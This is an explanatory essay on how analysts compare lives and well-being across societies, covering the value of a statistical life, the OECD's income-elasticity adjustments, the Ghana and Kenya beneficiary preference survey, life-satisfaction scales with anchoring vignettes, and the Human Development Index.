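Officials often need to compare the cost of a safety measure with the deaths it prevents. Li (2020), in *How we measured the value of a statistical life*, grants that many people find pricing a life repugnant, but argues that governments with limited money sometimes have to do it, for example when they set speed limits. Economists start from what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million, and on average one fewer would die. Economists call this $10 million the "value of a statistical life".

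Many poor countries have no studies of their own, so analysts adjust figures from elsewhere. The usual rule is

value in B = value in A × (income in B / income in A)^*e*,

where *e*, the income elasticity, describes how quickly the value changes with income. Suppose the value in A is $10 million and people in B have one-twentieth of the income. With an elasticity of 1, the value in B is $500,000. With an elasticity of 1.5, it is about $112,000.

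The current official guidance comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries. According to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, the OECD's researchers combined 277 studies. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives base values for a statistical life of $8.5 million for the United States, $8.4 million for the European Union and $2.7 million for the world. It recommends an elasticity of 1, with 1.5 as a check for poorer countries and 0.5 for rich ones. Raising the elasticity from 1 to 1.5 lowers Tanzania's value from about $240,000 to about $127,000, and reducing it to 0.5 lowers Luxembourg's from $19.2 million to $12.1 million.

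A lower dollar value for a life does not mean that the life matters less. Suppose the average income is $60,000 in A and $3,000 in B. With an income elasticity of 1, people in each society would pay one-sixtieth of a year's income to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, which is $1,000 in A and $50 in B. These payments imply values of $10 million and $500,000 per life. People in B may want to live just as much, but their $50 would have to come out of money for food or school fees. If an extra dollar does twenty times as much good in B as in A, the two values represent the same amount of welfare. With an elasticity of 1.5, an extra dollar would have to do about 89 times as much good in B for the two lives to count equally.

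Whether the lower figure is appropriate depends on who pays. Suppose B's government could lower everyone's risk by 1 in 10,000 at a cost of $300 each. If it taxed people to pay for this, they would lose things they need more. But if an international fund could save either one person in A or 19 people in B for the same money, it would value saving the one person at $10 million and saving the 19 at $9.5 million. This repeats the mistake Schumpeter found in treating prices as social values, because it weights people by what they can pay.

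Some economists would correct for this by giving more weight to benefits for poor people. The OECD leaves these weights out because experts disagree on whether and how to use them. It suggests that a single value may suit a closely associated group such as the European Union, or a policy on a shared problem such as climate change. For the European Union, it suggests $8.7 million, a figure that counts each country equally because each typically has one vote. So the value placed on reducing a Portuguese driver's risk can depend on whether officials treat Portugal or the whole Union as the society.

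Analysts who adjust only for income also assume that people in B would make the same choices as people in A if they were equally rich. People could make the same choices without sharing a religion or an idea of the good life, but cultures could well differ in how they weigh safety against money. The OECD's own figures give a reason to doubt the assumption. The base values for Americans and Europeans are almost the same, although Americans are considerably richer on average, so something besides income must affect these values.

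OHE's *What is a life worth in climate policy?* describes a review of 121 studies in which the value of a statistical life ranged from about $0.6 million to more than $13 million. The same low-emission zone can therefore look like good or poor value depending on which figure an analyst picks. The accompanying expert guidance asks analysts to match the method to the budget that will bear the effects and to explain their choice openly, rather than setting one figure for everyone.

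### Asking people in Ghana and Kenya

Researchers can ask poor people about their preferences instead of assuming they share rich people's. GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, needed to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that give poor families cash. Its staff had set the weights for such comparisons largely by their own judgement. In 2019 it funded a survey of beneficiaries' preferences by the research organisation IDinsight, budgeted at $474,374 (GiveWell, *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)*, 2019).

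*Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of about 1,800 adults from poor households in two regions of each country. Fewer than half could both read and write, so the interviewers first used pictures and examples to teach them about small risks. The interviewers then described an imaginary disease that would kill 20 people in 1,000 over ten years, and a medicine that would save 5 of the 20. They asked each person how much they would pay for the medicine, in instalments over the ten years.

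The average answer, adjusted for local prices, was $393. Dividing this by the 0.005 reduction in risk gives a value of about $79,000 per life. Starting from an American value of $9.4 million, the usual rule predicts about $14,000 for people this poor with an elasticity of 1.5, and about $122,000 with an elasticity of 1. The survey's result corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.1, so it fits the OECD's default better than the OECD's check for poorer countries.

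The interviewers also asked people to choose for their community. IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash?* (2019) gives the wording. Programme A would save six children under five and give $1,000 each to five very poor families. Programme B would save five children and give $1,000 to some larger number of families, which the interviewers varied. Another set of choices compared saving people of different ages. The two approaches gave very different values per life, shown here after adjustment for local prices:

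| Age of the person saved | From what people would pay themselves | From choices for the community |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | $93,000 | $229,000 |
| 5 to 18 | $77,000 | $181,000 |
| Adult under 40 | $84,000 | $25,000 |
| 40 and over | $72,000 | −$162,000 |

The negative figure cannot be taken literally. In longer interviews, nobody argued that it was bad for older people to live. The figure came out negative because many respondents always chose to save the young, however many older people they could have saved instead. The statistical model also assumed that all respondents had the same preferences, so in this case the method did assume agreement.

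They did not agree. About 38% always chose to save the extra child, even when the alternative was cash for 10,000 families. The share was 52% in Ghana and 24% in Kenya. The central estimate was that saving one child was worth as much as 91 cash transfers. It was 201 in Ghana and 14.5 in Kenya, but the margins of error are too wide to tell whether the two countries really differ. Some of those who always chose the child thought that lives and money could not morally be compared, so for them the two are incommensurable in a strong sense. Others doubted that the right people would get the cash or use it well, and better evidence about cash programmes might change their minds.

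The questions about paying for medicine had problems too. Only 63% of respondents passed the checks on whether they understood small risks, and the main estimate leaves out the rest. If people value risk consistently, a medicine that saves 10 people in 1,000 should be worth about twice as much to them as one that saves 5. But respondents asked first about the more effective medicine offered only about 1.5 times as much as those asked first about the other. All the choices were hypothetical, and the respondents represent poor households in four districts or counties, not Ghana and Kenya as a whole.

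IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* combined the methods into central values of $65,906 for a child under five and $40,721 for anyone older, without adjusting for local prices. These were 4.9 and 1.7 times the median values GiveWell's staff had used. GiveWell then gave more weight to saving lives. It had previously weighted people over five more heavily, and it switched to weighting both groups equally rather than favouring young children as the respondents did. GiveWell has written that it does not believe the results represent a credible set of preferences.

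That caution is reasonable, but the previous weights were the preferences of a small staff in another country. The survey's clearest results are that respondents valued preventing deaths more than the staff had, and valued saving young children more than saving adults. Both results held across several methods, though the exact figures varied.

### Scores for life satisfaction

Another method asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. They don't have to agree on what a good life contains. A researcher can average the answers of a Hutterite who judges her life by her faith and a surfer who judges his by the waves. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) calls such judgements life evaluation and separates them from passing moods and a sense of purpose. Close to 90% of OECD members collect life satisfaction data.

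A survey can estimate the average answer about as easily in a large society as in a small one. If answers typically lie about 2 points from the average, a random sample of 1,000 people will usually give an average within about 0.1 points of the true one, whether the nation has a million people or a billion.

A harder problem, which also affects surveys of values, is that people use scales differently. Individual habits largely cancel out in the averages, but a norm shared by a whole society does not. For example, if a society teaches its children that it is boastful to claim to be very happy, its average can be harder to compare with those of other societies.

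Researchers can try to correct for this with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whom every respondent rates on the same scale. One vignette might describe Maria, who has lost her job and lives in constant pain. Another might describe Rosa, who is healthy, has close friends and enjoys her work. Suppose the average ratings are:

| | Maria | Rosa | Themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
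| **Village** | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| **Nation** | 2 | 7 | 6 |

The villagers score themselves higher than the citizens do, but they also give Maria and Rosa higher scores. On a scale from Maria's life to Rosa's, the villagers are (7 − 4)/(9 − 4) = 60% of the way up and the citizens are (6 − 2)/(7 − 2) = 80% of the way up, so the nation scores higher after the correction.

The political scientist Gary King and colleagues made the method well known in 2004 with a comparison of China and Mexico. Chinese respondents claimed to have more say in their government than Mexican respondents did, although Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had ruled for seventy years. When the researchers used vignettes about people with more or less influence, the order reversed.

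The correction relies on two assumptions. People must rate themselves by the same standard they use for Maria and Rosa, and everyone must see the same thing in the descriptions. The second assumption is doubtful when the subject is a good life. If Rosa never prays, devout villagers may think she is missing what matters most and give her a 5. The researcher would then mistake their values for a habit of using low numbers. So using vignettes can make the comparison depend on shared values, which the original question avoided. Vignettes should work better for narrower questions, such as how much trouble people have walking.

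Researchers could avoid this difficulty by calibrating the scale with a question that has the same right answer for everyone, such as how dark a grey circle is. But people may use the scale differently when they rate circles than when they rate their own lives.

The OECD reports a consensus, after more than a decade of research, that the scores are still meaningful for policy despite differences in how people use scales. Large gaps between scores are especially hard to attribute to those differences. In 2025 the World Happiness Report gave an average of about 7.7 for Finland and 1.4 for Afghanistan, and modesty could hardly account for most of that gap. Gaps of half a point between distant cultures deserve less trust. Smith, Frieling and colleagues, in a working paper for the OECD, also found important gaps in the samples behind this research, with some populations underrepresented. The scores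 may therefore be least reliable for small, remote societies, the ones most unlike a modern nation.

### Indices of health, schooling and income

The Human Development Index relies on records and statistics more than on opinions. It scores health, schooling and income from 0 to 1 and gives them equal weight. *China enters very high human development group* (Shen, 2026) reports China's score in the 2026 edition as 0.813. *Estonia holds 37th place in UN human development ranking* (Daily Baltic, 2026) gives Estonia's score as 0.904, with a life expectancy of 79.5 years and an average income of $41,653. China has about a thousand times as many people as Estonia, but this doesn't affect the comparison, because each item is an average.

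The equal weights are harder to defend, since people who disagree about ends will want different ones. But some rankings do not depend on the weights, just as the farmers and the herders could both prefer the clinic to the ambulance. Here are three invented societies:

| | Health | Schooling | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valley (2,000 people)** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| **Plain (50 million)** | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
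| **Coast (50 million)** | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Valley is ahead of Plain on every item, so it has the higher score under any weights. Economists say that Valley dominates Plain.

Valley and Coast each lead on at least one measure, so their ranking depends on the weights. With equal weights, Valley averages 0.80 and Coast 0.78. Valley leads by 0.12 in health, and its largest deficit is 0.04, in income. Valley therefore stays ahead if health gets more than a quarter of the weight, however people divide the rest.

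Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) developed this kind of test in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*. They warn that other weights could in principle reverse any given judgement from such an index, unless one society scores at least as high as the other on every component. They call a comparison robust if no weights within a chosen range reverse it.

Even dominance requires agreement on one point, that more of each item is better. Hutterite children have traditionally left school at about 15, and many colonies would not regard five more years of schooling as a gain. An outsider who calls it a gain has to show that it improves Hutterites' lives. That is easier to show for basic literacy than for a degree that would take a young person away from the colony permanently.

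People can also disagree about what belongs on the list. The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2026* introduces a separate index of countries' relationship with nature. Countries with low human development average 0.62 on it, and those with very high human development average 0.61. If nature became a fourth item on the list, many poor countries would score higher than rich ones on at least one item, so the rich ones would no longer dominate them. Adding worship would have a similar effect if there were a way to measure it.

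Size affects these rankings regardless of values, because a big country's score averages over rich and poor regions. Suppose a country has ten equally populous regions, with scores that rise in steps of 0.02 from 0.72 to 0.90. As one country it scores about 0.81. If the regions became independent, the best would score 0.90 and the worst 0.72, although nobody's life had changed. The top three countries in 2026 are Iceland, Norway and Switzerland, the largest of which has only about nine million people. Comparing Iceland with a single Chinese city may be more informative than comparing it with the whole of China.
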